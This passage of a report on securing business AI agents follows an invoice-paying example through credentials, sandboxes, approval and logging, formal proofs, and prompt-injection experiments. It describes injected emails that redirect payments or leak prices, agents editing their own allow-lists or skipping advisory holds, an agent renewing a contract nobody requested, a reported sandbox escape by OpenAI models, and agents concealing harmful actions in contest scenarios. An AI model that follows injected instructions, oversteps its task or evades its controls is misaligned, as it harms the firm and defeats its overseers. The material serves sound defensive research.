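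Firms can make two opposite mistakes when deciding how an agent logs in. If it uses the bookkeeper's login, it can do everything the bookkeeper can, and nobody can tell from the payment records which of them acted. If it has its own account with broad access, people can use it to reach resources they could not open themselves, as the contractor did in the shared Slack channel. Delegation "on behalf of" a user addresses both problems, because the credential identifies both the agent and the person and grants no more access than the person already has. Credentials can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine ties each agent's identity to a trusted runtime environment, so a thief cannot use the credential elsewhere.

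The service also issues a task token, which records who asked for the work, which agent is doing it, its purpose and when the permission ends. In this case the purpose is to pay invoices against open purchase orders today. When the agent needs the mailbox, the harness exchanges the task token for a narrower credential, perhaps read access to that one mailbox for fifteen minutes. The exchange service refuses if the requested access falls outside the task. OpenAI favours this arrangement because it lets the firm set limits before any credential for the mailbox exists.

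The token restricts the agent only as tightly as its written scope does. A scope such as "Keep invoice processing running" would cover almost anything. The mailbox may also offer only coarse permissions, in which case it cannot enforce a narrower purpose written in the token. IMDA noted in May that standard protocols for fine-grained agent permissions were still in development.

### Credentials the model never sees

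In Anthropic's first design for Managed Agents, code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker could therefore get the credentials just by injecting an instruction that persuaded the model to read its own environment. The engineers decided against relying on weaker credentials, because that would mean assuming limits on what an increasingly capable model could do with them. Instead, they moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach.

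A credential broker is the component that makes this workable. NVIDIA's *Providers* documents one in detail for OpenShell, the company's open-source software for running agents under restrictions. The sandbox starts with a placeholder, a meaningless string, where the key to the accounts system would normally be. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, and a proxy outside the sandbox intercepts the request and makes two checks:

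- The network policy must allow this program to contact this destination.
- The credential's own list of permitted uses must include the same host, port and path.

If both pass, the proxy swaps in the real key and forwards the request. Otherwise it returns an error. For example, a firm might allow its agent to contact a file-upload site, but the proxy would still refuse to send a GitHub token there. The proxy also returns an error if a placeholder is expired or unrecognised. The OpenShell gateway can also hold a long-lived secret and use it to obtain short-lived access tokens, so the credential sent with a request soon expires.

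A broker stops an attacker from stealing the key, but the attacker can still use it through the agent. If instructions injected through an email cause the agent to request every supplier's prices from the accounts system, the broker attaches a valid key to that request as it would to any other. OpenShell's proxy also leaves responses unchanged, so if a service includes a secret in its reply, the agent receives it.

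### The sandbox and the way out of it

Some invoices arrive as awkward PDFs, and the agent writes a short script to extract the figures. The script and the PDF go into the sandbox, where the operating system checks each file the script tries to open and limits the script's privileges. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a package that runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, keeps the system directories read-only, allows writing only in a few locations and runs the agent without administrator rights. NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026) adds that these limits are fixed when the sandbox starts and the agent cannot change them afterwards. The extracted figures are still untrusted because an attacker may have written the PDF.

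Sandboxes differ in strength. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a flaw there can let code escape. IMDA therefore considers basic containers insufficient without further safeguards. Formal verification, which the next section covers, can give stronger assurance that some of a sandbox's restrictions hold.

File restrictions alone would let the script send the PDF anywhere on the internet, so the firm also needs an egress proxy. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes one that blocks every outgoing connection unless the policy lists its destination. The proxy checks the host, the port and the program making the connection. It identifies the program by the file path the kernel reports and by a cryptographic fingerprint, so an agent loses access if it replaces an approved program with another of the same name.

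With inspection on, the proxy also decrypts web traffic and checks each request's method and path, so the agent might be able to read a supplier's record but not delete it. With inspection off, the proxy approves the connection and then passes along whatever the agent sends. Some software works only with inspection off, which is why NVIDIA exempts the npm package registry. Data can still leak through an inspected destination if it accepts uploads, and NVIDIA warns that each permitted endpoint is a potential route for data theft.

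### The payment and the renewal

When a payment request reaches the payment system, the earlier controls have established only that a known agent, working for a known person, may send it requests. The payment system then applies the firm's rules. It checks that the supplier exists, that the bank details match those on file, that the request cites an open purchase order and that the amount is below £2,000. It also accepts no more than ten payments a day from the agent. It then makes the payment, refuses it or holds it for approval.

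OpenAI advises firms to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. An agent often has several routes to the same effect. For example, it might pay through a dedicated tool, the bank's website or a script. A limit in the payment system covers all three, while a limit inside the tool covers only the first. Goel describes a similar case in which a coding agent sits in a tight sandbox but can start the firm's automated build pipeline, which runs elsewhere with production credentials. Tightening the sandbox wouldn't limit the pipeline, so the firm has to restrict what the pipeline will deploy.

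A control at the far end is limited because it has little information about why the agent is acting. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the price within the limit, but renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably have recognised a new commitment and asked, while conventional software would have stopped because it had no rule for renewals. An agent can infer that the renewal serves its goal and go ahead, with every component permitting the payment.

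The renewal has no open purchase order, so under the purchase-order rule the payment system holds the request and sends it to an approval service. The approver should see the proposed effect, such as a twelve-month contract with a named vendor at a stated price, because they can learn very little from the vendor's name alone. The approver also needs authority to sign contracts, which the bookkeeper may not have. If the approver agrees, the service issues a short-lived permission for that one renewal.

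Approval can fail because people click through requests without reading them, which a later section examines. It can also grant more than the approver intended. According to NVIDIA, when an operator of NemoClaw approves a blocked network destination, the software adds it to the sandbox's policy, where it stays through restarts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. An approval meant for one download can therefore stay in force for months. OpenAI recommends time-limited permissions and reassessing the task after each one.

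The hold must also be enforced. A system prompt that tells the agent to ask first is advisory, and IMDA warns that the agent may bypass or "forget" it. IMDA suggests testing refusals as well as approvals. A tester can tell the agent to clean up a folder, deny its deletion request, and check whether the files are still there.

### The record, and stopping the agent

Each step should leave an entry in a log that the agent cannot alter. For the renewal, the entry would give the bookkeeper's name, the agent and task identifiers, the proposed contract, the rule that paused it, the approver's decision and the final result. The log should record the attempt and the result separately so that an investigator can tell a blocked theft from a completed one. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes Managed Agents as keeping an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result.

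Logs can fail for ordinary reasons. According to IMDA, OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary directory that the computer clears at every restart. In a hybrid deployment, the provider's record of the run and the firm's record of the payment may share no identifier. Logs that contain full prompts and invoices are also a target for theft, so OpenAI advises firms to keep the details of each decision but store as little of the content as possible.

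OpenAI treats stopping a task and revoking its authority as separate operations, and responders need both because either one alone can leave work running. If the bookkeeper notices an odd payment at 10:40 and presses stop, the harness ends the task, but a credential it obtained at 10:35 remains valid until 10:50, and an export job that already holds the credential can continue. If responders only revoke the credential, a script in the sandbox can keep working with data it has already downloaded.

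Responders use the task identifier to find the processes running and the credentials issued under it. They stop the processes, revoke the credentials and block any new ones of either kind, then check that work passed to other systems has stopped. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority involved so that unaffected work can continue. Some tokens can't be cancelled before they expire, which is a good reason to make them short-lived. Revoking credentials doesn't reverse payments that have already cleared.

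A compromised agent may remain compromised after a restart if the attacker's text is in its memory. IMDA recommends rebuilding the agent from a clean image and reviewing its memory and connected services, since the contamination may have spread outside the machine.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

Most of these components would be useless if the agent could edit them. An agent with a shell can change any file its account can write to, which might include its own list of permitted sites. It might edit that list without malice, just to finish a download that the list blocks. IMDA therefore wants the kill switch, the limits on outbound traffic and the logs to be run by a separate layer that the agent can neither reach nor change.

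NVIDIA (2026) builds OpenShell around the same idea and treats the agent as untrusted throughout its run. A gateway manages sandboxes and policies, a supervisor checks outgoing requests and handles credentials, and both run outside the sandbox. A policy prover checks that a policy's permissions stay within a limit the organisation has set. NVIDIA also sells a processor for monitoring agents separately from the computer they run on.

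The separation is never perfect. In NemoClaw, the OpenClaw gateway and the agent run under the same user account inside the sandbox, so the agent can interfere with the gateway's process or imitate it. NVIDIA lists this as a known limitation and tells operators to rely on the outer OpenShell layer. It also assumes the agent can change its own configuration files. A few months earlier, in June, NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) had described OpenClaw's configuration directory as immutable. A firm still relying on that description would be trusting a boundary that NVIDIA no longer claims.

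### Skills, connectors and updates

A firm can put all these controls in place and then undermine them by giving the agent a new ability. Skills are an obvious way for this to happen. IMDA cites scans by Koi Security that had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, by mid-February 2026.

Vetting starts with where a skill comes from. IMDA looks for public source code, a known publisher and evidence that the installable package was built from that code. It tells firms to avoid skills that request permissions beyond their stated purpose. A reviewer then reads the parts that access files, the shell, the network or credentials. OpenAI prefers skills that the organisation owns and maintains, and points out that scanning does not replace limits at run time. A scanner may miss a plain English sentence that becomes harmful only once the agent has access to payments.

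The firm records each approved skill or connector in a registry, with its owner, its expected effects and the agents that may use it. Reviewers should also consider combinations of these, such as a connector that reads customer records and a tool that sends external mail.

Approval also has to lapse when the ability changes. Suppose the firm approved a connector that could only read supplier records, and an update adds an action for editing bank details. The agent could start using the new action once it appeared in its list of tools. A gateway can prevent this by comparing the connector's current actions with those in the registry and blocking anything new until the owner has reviewed it. This catches new actions and parameters, but not cases where the operator of a remote service changes what an existing action does and keeps its name. For those, the firm depends on contracts, monitoring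 and limits in the affected system.

Anthropic's platform has a simple version of this gate, described in *Permission policies*. A customer can have a tool run automatically, pause for approval, or have Anthropic's server evaluate each call. By default, built-in tools run automatically, but tools that arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to services, pause for approval so that an action an outside operator adds later cannot run unnoticed. These policies do not cover custom tools that run in the customer's own application.

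### What the products supply

NemoClaw adds much of what OpenClaw's default installation lacks, including the sandbox, the egress proxy and the credential broker. It also removes compilers and network-probing tools that an intruder could use. According to NVIDIA, it supports other agents too, including Hermes and LangChain's. OpenClaw's developers have since documented their own credential mechanism. The agent handles a placeholder, which the egress boundary replaces with the real secret for one permitted host.

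Two firms that run NemoClaw can have very different exposure, because the protection depends heavily on the options each operator picks. Setup defaults to a "Balanced" tier, which opens access to several public software repositories, and some packages there may be malicious. The "Personal" tier lets any program in the sandbox contact almost any address on the two standard web ports, without inspection or further approval. The Slack option lets the agent post in every channel its token can reach.

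Defaults matter on commercial platforms too. Anthropic stores customers' keys in vaults. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and that the real key is added to the request at the network boundary, for domains the customer has approved. The company Pluto Security tested Claude Managed Agents and found that its network controls held, but that the default setting allows unrestricted outbound internet access. It called changing this setting the most valuable security adjustment a customer can make.

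OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with stricter limits. Bengio and colleagues report that it runs in an isolated environment with network access off by default and can edit files only in the active workspace. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically so that websites can tell it from an impostor. In April, OpenAI added local execution to its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* contrasts this with Anthropic's hybrid approach, which runs the agent loop and the tools on different companies' infrastructure.

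The large cloud companies mostly extend the permission systems they already sell. Amazon presents its existing identity and access service as the way to enforce least privilege, the minimum access a task needs. Its guidance also describes agents that start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy when a security event occurs. In addition to its runtime-bound identities, Google has proposed running agents in hardware-protected environments where data stays encrypted during processing. For Microsoft, Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of how agents fail, which treats identity as critical, and layered evaluation in the company's Foundry platform. Both help a firm decide what to restrict, but neither is an enforced control.

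Customers of any of these services still have to write the rule about purchase orders, because a provider that supplies sandboxes and vaults to thousands of firms cannot know which payments each firm would regard as a new commitment.

### Misuse of access the task needs

The invoice agent must read and answer suppliers' mail to resolve queries such as one about a missing delivery note. An attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox can include in an ordinary query a question about what the firm pays that supplier's competitors. If the model complies, the agent looks up the prices in the accounts system, which the task allows, and sends them to an address on the approved list. The broker attaches a valid credential, the proxy allows the reply because its destination is permitted, and the log entries look routine.

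Payments have the same weakness. A dishonest supplier could invoice for goods it never sent and tell the agent, in the invoice text, that the warehouse has confirmed delivery. The supplier, bank details and purchase order would all be genuine. Only the agent's judgement about the delivery would be wrong, and no wrapper checks that judgement.

A firm can reduce this exposure by redesigning the work. It could hide competitors' prices from the agent, or require the warehouse system to confirm each delivery before the payment system releases money. Each change makes the agent somewhat less useful or adds a step for somebody else. The firm can at least estimate the harm that remains. OpenAI calls it the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. With a limit of £2,000 a payment and ten payments a day, this agent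 could send out almost £20,000 daily, plus anything it gives away by email.

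## What can be proved about the limits on an agent

The invoice agent can pay out at most £20,000 a day if the payment system enforces its limits correctly. Testing can find faults in such software but cannot show that none remain. A mathematical proof can rule out violations of one exactly stated property, under exactly stated assumptions. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a language model will do with a given email, so researchers assume it may output anything and prove properties of the code between its output and the outside world.

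Computer scientists call the code that checks a model's tool calls a reference monitor. *Trident* (2026) describes a design that places three language models behind one monitor, and every guarantee concerns the monitor alone. A firm with such a guarantee can replace the model without redoing the proof, and the guarantee holds even if the model follows every injected instruction. But the monitor can check only the tool and arguments in each call, and perhaps where the arguments came from, so it cannot judge whether a payment is sensible.

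### Privileges, capabilities and flows

Much of the theory is about fifty years old. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, least privilege, means that a program holds only the authority its job needs. Another, complete mediation, means that the system checks every access. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the checking code to be small and simple, and the system to refuse any access that nobody had granted.

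Least privilege can be defined exactly for agents, but it is hard to apply. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) let *T(q)* be the smallest set of actions that fulfils a user's request *q*, counting both tool calls and messages to other agents, with their arguments. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action outside *T(q)*. As Ji and colleagues acknowledge, the definition relies on an oracle to supply *T(q)*. Nobody can list the payments the invoice agent should make before somebody has read the invoices. Practical systems therefore permit more actions than *T(q)* contains, and attackers exploit the extra ones.

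A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object, together with rights to use it. Most operating systems decide access by user, so every program a user runs can open every file that user can. In a capability system, a program starts with no access and can act only through the references it has been given. This removes the "ambient authority" that Goel warned about. It also helps against the confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged program tricks a more privileged one into acting for it. Ji and colleagues give the example of a phone app that has no permission to read the location but gets it through the system settings app. An agent that obeys an attacker's email is a confused deputy too, like the settings app.

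While capabilities determine which program can call which function, information-flow control determines which data may influence which actions. The system labels data by origin or sensitivity, such as "untrusted" for an email, and anything computed from that data keeps the label. The payment tool can then reject an account number labelled untrusted. Researchers try to prove a property called noninterference, which holds if two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs always produce the same trusted outputs.

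### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known rule about information flow in agents is to avoid the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. Applying it requires no labels. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that the channel can be almost anything, including a request to load an image or a link that the user clicks. He is also deeply suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because that rate is not good enough in web security.

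Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously. It should at least be supervised, through human approval or some other reliable check. Because property C includes changing state, the rule also covers the email that tells an agent to delete things, an attack the trifecta leaves out.

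Meta illustrates the options with an email assistant. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The invoice agent reads suppliers' mail, sees the accounts and makes payments, so it has all three properties. Its firm chose to restrict recipients and payees, which failed when the attacker had taken over an approved supplier's mailbox.

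Meta also allows an agent to change which of the Rule of Two's properties it has during a session, for example by browsing the internet first and then opening internal systems with external communication turned off. Meta says that satisfying the rule is not enough, because the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule is a design aid that no theorem supports, and an enforced control still has to ensure that the agent does not have the property it is supposed to lack.

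### ClawLess: writing the rules in logic

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that agents can carry out sophisticated attacks against any security mechanism and that somebody will eventually lure them into doing so. Its framework describes a computer as a set of entities, such as files, processes and network sockets (the endpoints of connections). It defines what each of three scopes may do to each entity. The scopes are the monitor, the agent, and a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads.

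The permissions are read, write, append, no-execute and visible. "Visible" lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it, much like the placeholder in a credential broker. "No-execute" is a restriction that the model treats as a permission, because a trusted scope should be less willing to run foreign code. With that convention, one rule covers every entity *e*:

P(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ P(*e*, Agent) ⊆ P(*e*, Monitor)

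In words, a less trusted scope never has a permission that a more trusted one lacks. Another rule involves time. If the agent reads a sensitive file *f* at time *t*, it may not write to an outbound socket *s* at any later moment:

Read(*f*, *t*) ⇒ □ ¬Write(*s*)

The square means "at all future times". This is close to the lethal trifecta, except that it assumes exposure to untrusted content. Without the time element, the firm would have to deny the agent either the file or the network from the start.

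A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once, checks a proposed configuration against the policies. For instance, it would flag a configuration that lets the agent run a downloaded script outside the sandbox. A compiler then turns the policies into rules about system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system for files and connections. The monitor intercepts each call and checks it against those rules.

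A configuration that passes the solver is guaranteed to obey the stated policies whatever the agent does, as long as the software and hardware that enforce them have no flaws. Lu and colleagues concede that flawless software and hardware do not exist in practice, so they keep the trusted part small. The solver also does not show that the compiler translated the policies correctly or that the monitor catches every relevant call.

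*ClawLess* includes no measurements of attacks stopped or tasks completed, so it is unknown how much useful work its rules would block. They could block a lot of office work. Taken literally, the rule about time would stop the invoice agent from answering suppliers once it had opened the accounts. It would also cut the agent off from a model hosted by a provider, because the harness sends text to that model through an outbound socket. A firm would have to make exceptions, and data can leave through each of them.

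### A team that breaks the rule when no member does

Firms can also divide work among several agents so that each needs little access. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tests how much this helps, using the example of an accounts-payable team of five agents. Only the email agent reads suppliers' mail. The invoice agent compares invoices with orders and receipts, the approval agent approves payments, and the payment agent makes them. A coordinator takes the user's requests and maintains the bank's list of payees.

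Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two on its own. The payment agent, for example, can see the bank's records and move money, but it never reads an email. However, the email agent passes text to the invoice agent, which passes text to the coordinator and writes notes in a shared ledger that the approval and payment agents read. Text that an attacker puts in an email can reach the other agents by the same routes.

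Alhindi's whole-team check draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can pass text to the second, directly or through a shared tool. It then finds every agent that untrusted text can reach and every agent that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent in both groups can change state or send something out. All of the five agents except the email agent meet that description.

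Such a check depends on an accurate map of who can reach whom. In most deployments, that information is scattered across tokens, network rules and framework code. Alhindi therefore runs the team on seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Machine-checked proofs show that seL4's code matches its specification and that components can change or read only what their capabilities allow. The kernel's small size matters because ordinary enforcement software is large and has failed before. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment by exploiting a flaw in the environment's only link to the outside, a software-package proxy.

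Each agent and each tool runs in its own protection domain, a program with its own memory and capabilities. The kernel blocks an agent's call to a tool unless the agent has a capability for that tool. The bank tool has a separate channel for each function, so a payment requires both the approval agent and the payment agent. The kernel attaches a number to each call that the caller cannot change, so the ledger can record who made the call. Each agent also has its own budget of processor time, and a supervisor can stop one agent while the rest keep running.

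A generator turns a short policy file into a full description of the system, which for this team lists 22 protection domains, 43 channels and 74 shared memory regions. The description does not change after the system starts. The check reads the same description that the kernel enforces, so no agent can reach a tool or another agent by a path missing from it.

Alhindi then attacked the running team with an email from a supplier's usual address. It contained a genuine invoice and an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7 of those. No money went to the attacker, because each invoice had already been approved with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

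The fix was to replace the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program that returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 further runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. This fix suits invoices better than customer complaints, which somebody has to read in full. The check also treats the parsed fields as clean, although the sender still chooses the total.

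### What the kernel stopped on AgentDojo

Alhindi also ran the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo, running each of 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one three times. The model was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, so it was more than two years old at the time of the study and far weaker than current models. In one configuration the agent held capabilities for every function, and in the other it held only those its task needed. The model saw the full list of functions in both, so the comparison isolates the effect of the capabilities.

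| | Every function | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs in which the attack succeeded | 48% (358 of 747) | 7% (52 of 747) |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

Under attack, the model made 2,095 calls to functions outside its task, and the kernel refused all of them. These refusals stopped 233 of the 358 attacks that had succeeded when the model could call every function. Another 90 of the 358 failed without a refusal, for example because the model did not follow the injected instructions that time.

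Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker's goal required, to simulate an attacker who controls the agent's code. With every function available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With only the task's functions available, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 (73%), and the other 67 (27%) succeeded. The 27% is a better basis for a firm's planning than the 7%, because it does not depend on the model. The gap between the two suggests that GPT-4o mini often failed to complete attacks that the kernel would have allowed. A newer model might resist more injections, or it might be better at carrying out the ones it follows.

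The drop in task completion from 68% to 58% was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of that size. The permissions were also a best case, because Alhindi took them from AgentDojo's own solution to each task. An administrator who grants access before knowing the task would probably grant more.

seL4's proofs do not extend to this prototype. It used a debug build on emulated hardware, with a scheduler the proofs do not cover, and the software that sets up the protection domains is not yet verified. Even in a verified configuration, the proofs assume correct hardware and exclude leaks through timing. The experiment is good evidence about what capabilities can stop, and weaker evidence that anyone could deploy this system with a proof behind it today.

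About half of the attacks that still succeeded used the function for sending money and named the attacker as the payee. The task needed that function to pay a bill, and a capability to send money does not limit who receives it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Suppose the bookkeeper asks CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, to pay Northwind's latest invoice. CaMeL can refuse the payment because it tracks where the payee's account number came from.

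1. A privileged model receives the request and writes a short program before anyone opens the mail. The program fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values. Injected text may fool this model into returning a false account number, but it cannot add a step to the program.
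4. The values keep the email's label. *SPA* (2026), a later design of the same kind, makes this rule explicit: the quarantined model's output inherits the restrictions on its input.
5. Before the payment, a policy checks the origin of each argument. The account number came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the call and the run ends.

CaMeL's protection assumes that the user's request is honest, the labels and policies are correct, and the interpreter tracks every flow. If these assumptions hold, outside text cannot choose the agent's steps or supply a value that a policy reserves for trusted sources.

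CaMeL greatly reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. In *Trident*'s tests, it completed 42% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1, against 83% for an undefended agent, and 46% against 87% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from 2025. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but none succeeded against the undefended Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo either. With that model, the firm would give up about 40 percentage points of task completion for protection against attacks outside the benchmark.

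CaMeL does much worse when the email determines what needs doing, as in "take care of what the caterer asks for". *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that a plan made in advance cannot use information revealed only during execution, unless the system allows some replanning or feedback. *Trident* includes a benchmark of 45 tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to such information. CaMeL completed between 7% and 9% of them when there was no attack. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, the policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker.

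### Leaks in the tracking, and designs with proofs

No theorem shows that CaMeL's tracking is complete, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example in which it fails. In a simplified version, a program sets a public variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. If a later line sends an email only when "rich" is true, the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high.

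The other example uses the retry loop, which runs outside the tracked code. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can trigger repeated attempts can extract the rest bit by bit.

Garby and colleagues respond with a small programming language in which every value has a label and every step of a computation passes the labels on. They prove a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. The guarantee allows a small leak through runs that never finish. If two runs differ only in data hidden from an observer, the probabilities of what the observer sees differ by at most the average chance that the runs do not finish. The Lean proof assistant checked the proofs, which also cover the interpreter that calls the model.

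Their agent tests its program on invented data before the real run. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, against 38% for CaMeL with its policies on and 67% with them off. Across three models, attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Part of its usefulness comes from "endorsement", in which the generated program relabels a chosen untrusted value as trusted. After an endorsement, the theorem still guarantees that secrets are protected, but it no longer guarantees that the endorsed value cannot influence trusted actions.

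*Trident* permits replanning but limits how much information from outside text can reach the planner. The planner never reads an email itself. It sends a quarantined model questions that have a fixed set of answers, and the monitor counts each answer towards a limit. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among *k* categories counts as log₂ *k* bits. If the limits are β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as a failed call, an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) observable sequences of actions, for fixed trusted inputs and randomness. Each call must also pass a policy that the administrator wrote in advance. The proofs of both guarantees are machine-checked, and they assume that tools describe their data accurately and that nothing bypasses the monitor.

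Across four models, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of attacked runs on the benchmark where CaMeL completed about 10%. The bound is loose, because the median run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for signals, and 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. Even one bit is enough to choose a harmful action if the policy permits that action. The budgets were set too high to affect the main experiments, so the protection there came from the policies, the user's approvals and hiding the text.

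### Least autonomy across a firm

A firm with dozens of agents running on ordinary software has no single specification like Alhindi's to check. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to review permissions on paper. Such a review matters because an agent without access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access, or influence an agent that has it.

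Parisel first measures how far apart two actions are in the organisation. The firm arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole firm at depth 0, divisions at depth 1 and so on. If the smallest unit containing both resources is at depth *D*, the distance is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1)

where *F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. In the worked example, sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering, which share a division, are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22 apart. Two within Finance are at most 0.055 apart. Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius", but it measures organisational separation rather than harm.

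One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The analysis records this influence as an arrow only when the actions involved span at least a distance θ, which the firm chooses. An agent's effective autonomy is its own set of actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. A system satisfies least autonomy when three conditions hold:

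- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a limit τ.
- The firm has explicitly authorised every arrow.
- No group of agents can collude. Collusion here means that one agent can approve access that another uses while either can influence the other, or that influence joins areas the firm wants to keep separate.

In the example, one agent can write wire transfers and add entries to a signing queue. Another agent reads the queue and the release manifest for the firm's software. Each stays within its own limits, but a queue entry can authorise access to the manifest, so the pair fails the collusion test.

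The main result about collusion is monotonicity. Lowering the threshold θ only adds arrows, so it can never remove a collusion finding. Adding agents to the group under review can never remove one either. A reviewer who finds no collusion among all the agents at a low threshold therefore does not need to check smaller groups or higher thresholds.

The results depend heavily on θ. At the example's value of 0.22, the analysis would produce no arrows for Alhindi's accounts-payable team if all the team's resources were within Finance, and it would miss the path from a supplier's email to the list of payees. It also ignores the order of events and assigns no distance between reading a record and deleting it.

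Parisel assumes that the firm has described its hierarchy, permissions and approval rules correctly, and guarantees only that the check's result follows from that description. The theory does not enforce the result while agents run. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows how many useful connections a firm would have to cut to pass the check.

### Permitted calls and mistaken policies

All these methods leave the firm exposed to a call that is permitted but wrong. Alhindi points out that the approval agent can approve a false invoice without failing any capability check. Tracking the origin of data does not remove this risk either. In *Trident*'s example of a caterer's bill, the payee must come from the firm's vendor records, but the amount has to come from the email because no trusted record contains it. The policy accepts any amount up to $5,000, so an attacker who controls the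 email could inflate a smaller bill to that figure.

The policy itself may also be wrong. *Trident* ran 909 attacks on AgentDojo with each of four models and assumed an ideal user who rejects every approval request that shows the attacker's action. One attack, which involved telling the agent to visit a web page, still succeeded. The hand-written policy allowed this without approval in any Slack task, and the monitor enforced the policy correctly. A solver can compare policies, as in *ClawLess*, but someone still has to decide what the firm should permit.

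*Trident* also reports a run on its own benchmark with generic policies instead of hand-written ones. The agent completed 52.5% of attacked runs, down from 54.2%, and the ideal user still stopped every attack. When the test approved every request automatically, attacks succeeded in 5.8% of runs, up from 4.1%. Hand-written policies did little better than generic ones on these tasks, and much of the remaining protection depended on the person approving the requests.

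## Experiments that attack agents and agent products

Proofs about permissions assume that the model may output anything, so only experiments can show how often a real model makes a call that is permitted but harmful. Some researchers invite the public to attack models in simulated tasks. Others attack a complete product such as OpenClaw, including its tools, memory and skills.

### A public contest against 13 models

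Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a three-week public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the scenarios, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper.

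In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of outside content that the agent was about to read. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail. The participant had to write a fake marketing email that made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as email, and 15 involved coding. In the other eight, the agent operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

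In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it. Ordinary code checked for the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it. The headline rates are therefore too low for some purposes, such as assessing the invoice agent, because a fraudulent payment costs the firm the same whether or not the agent's summary mentions it. The relevant figure there is how often the agent took the harmful action, concealed or not. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3% of attempts.

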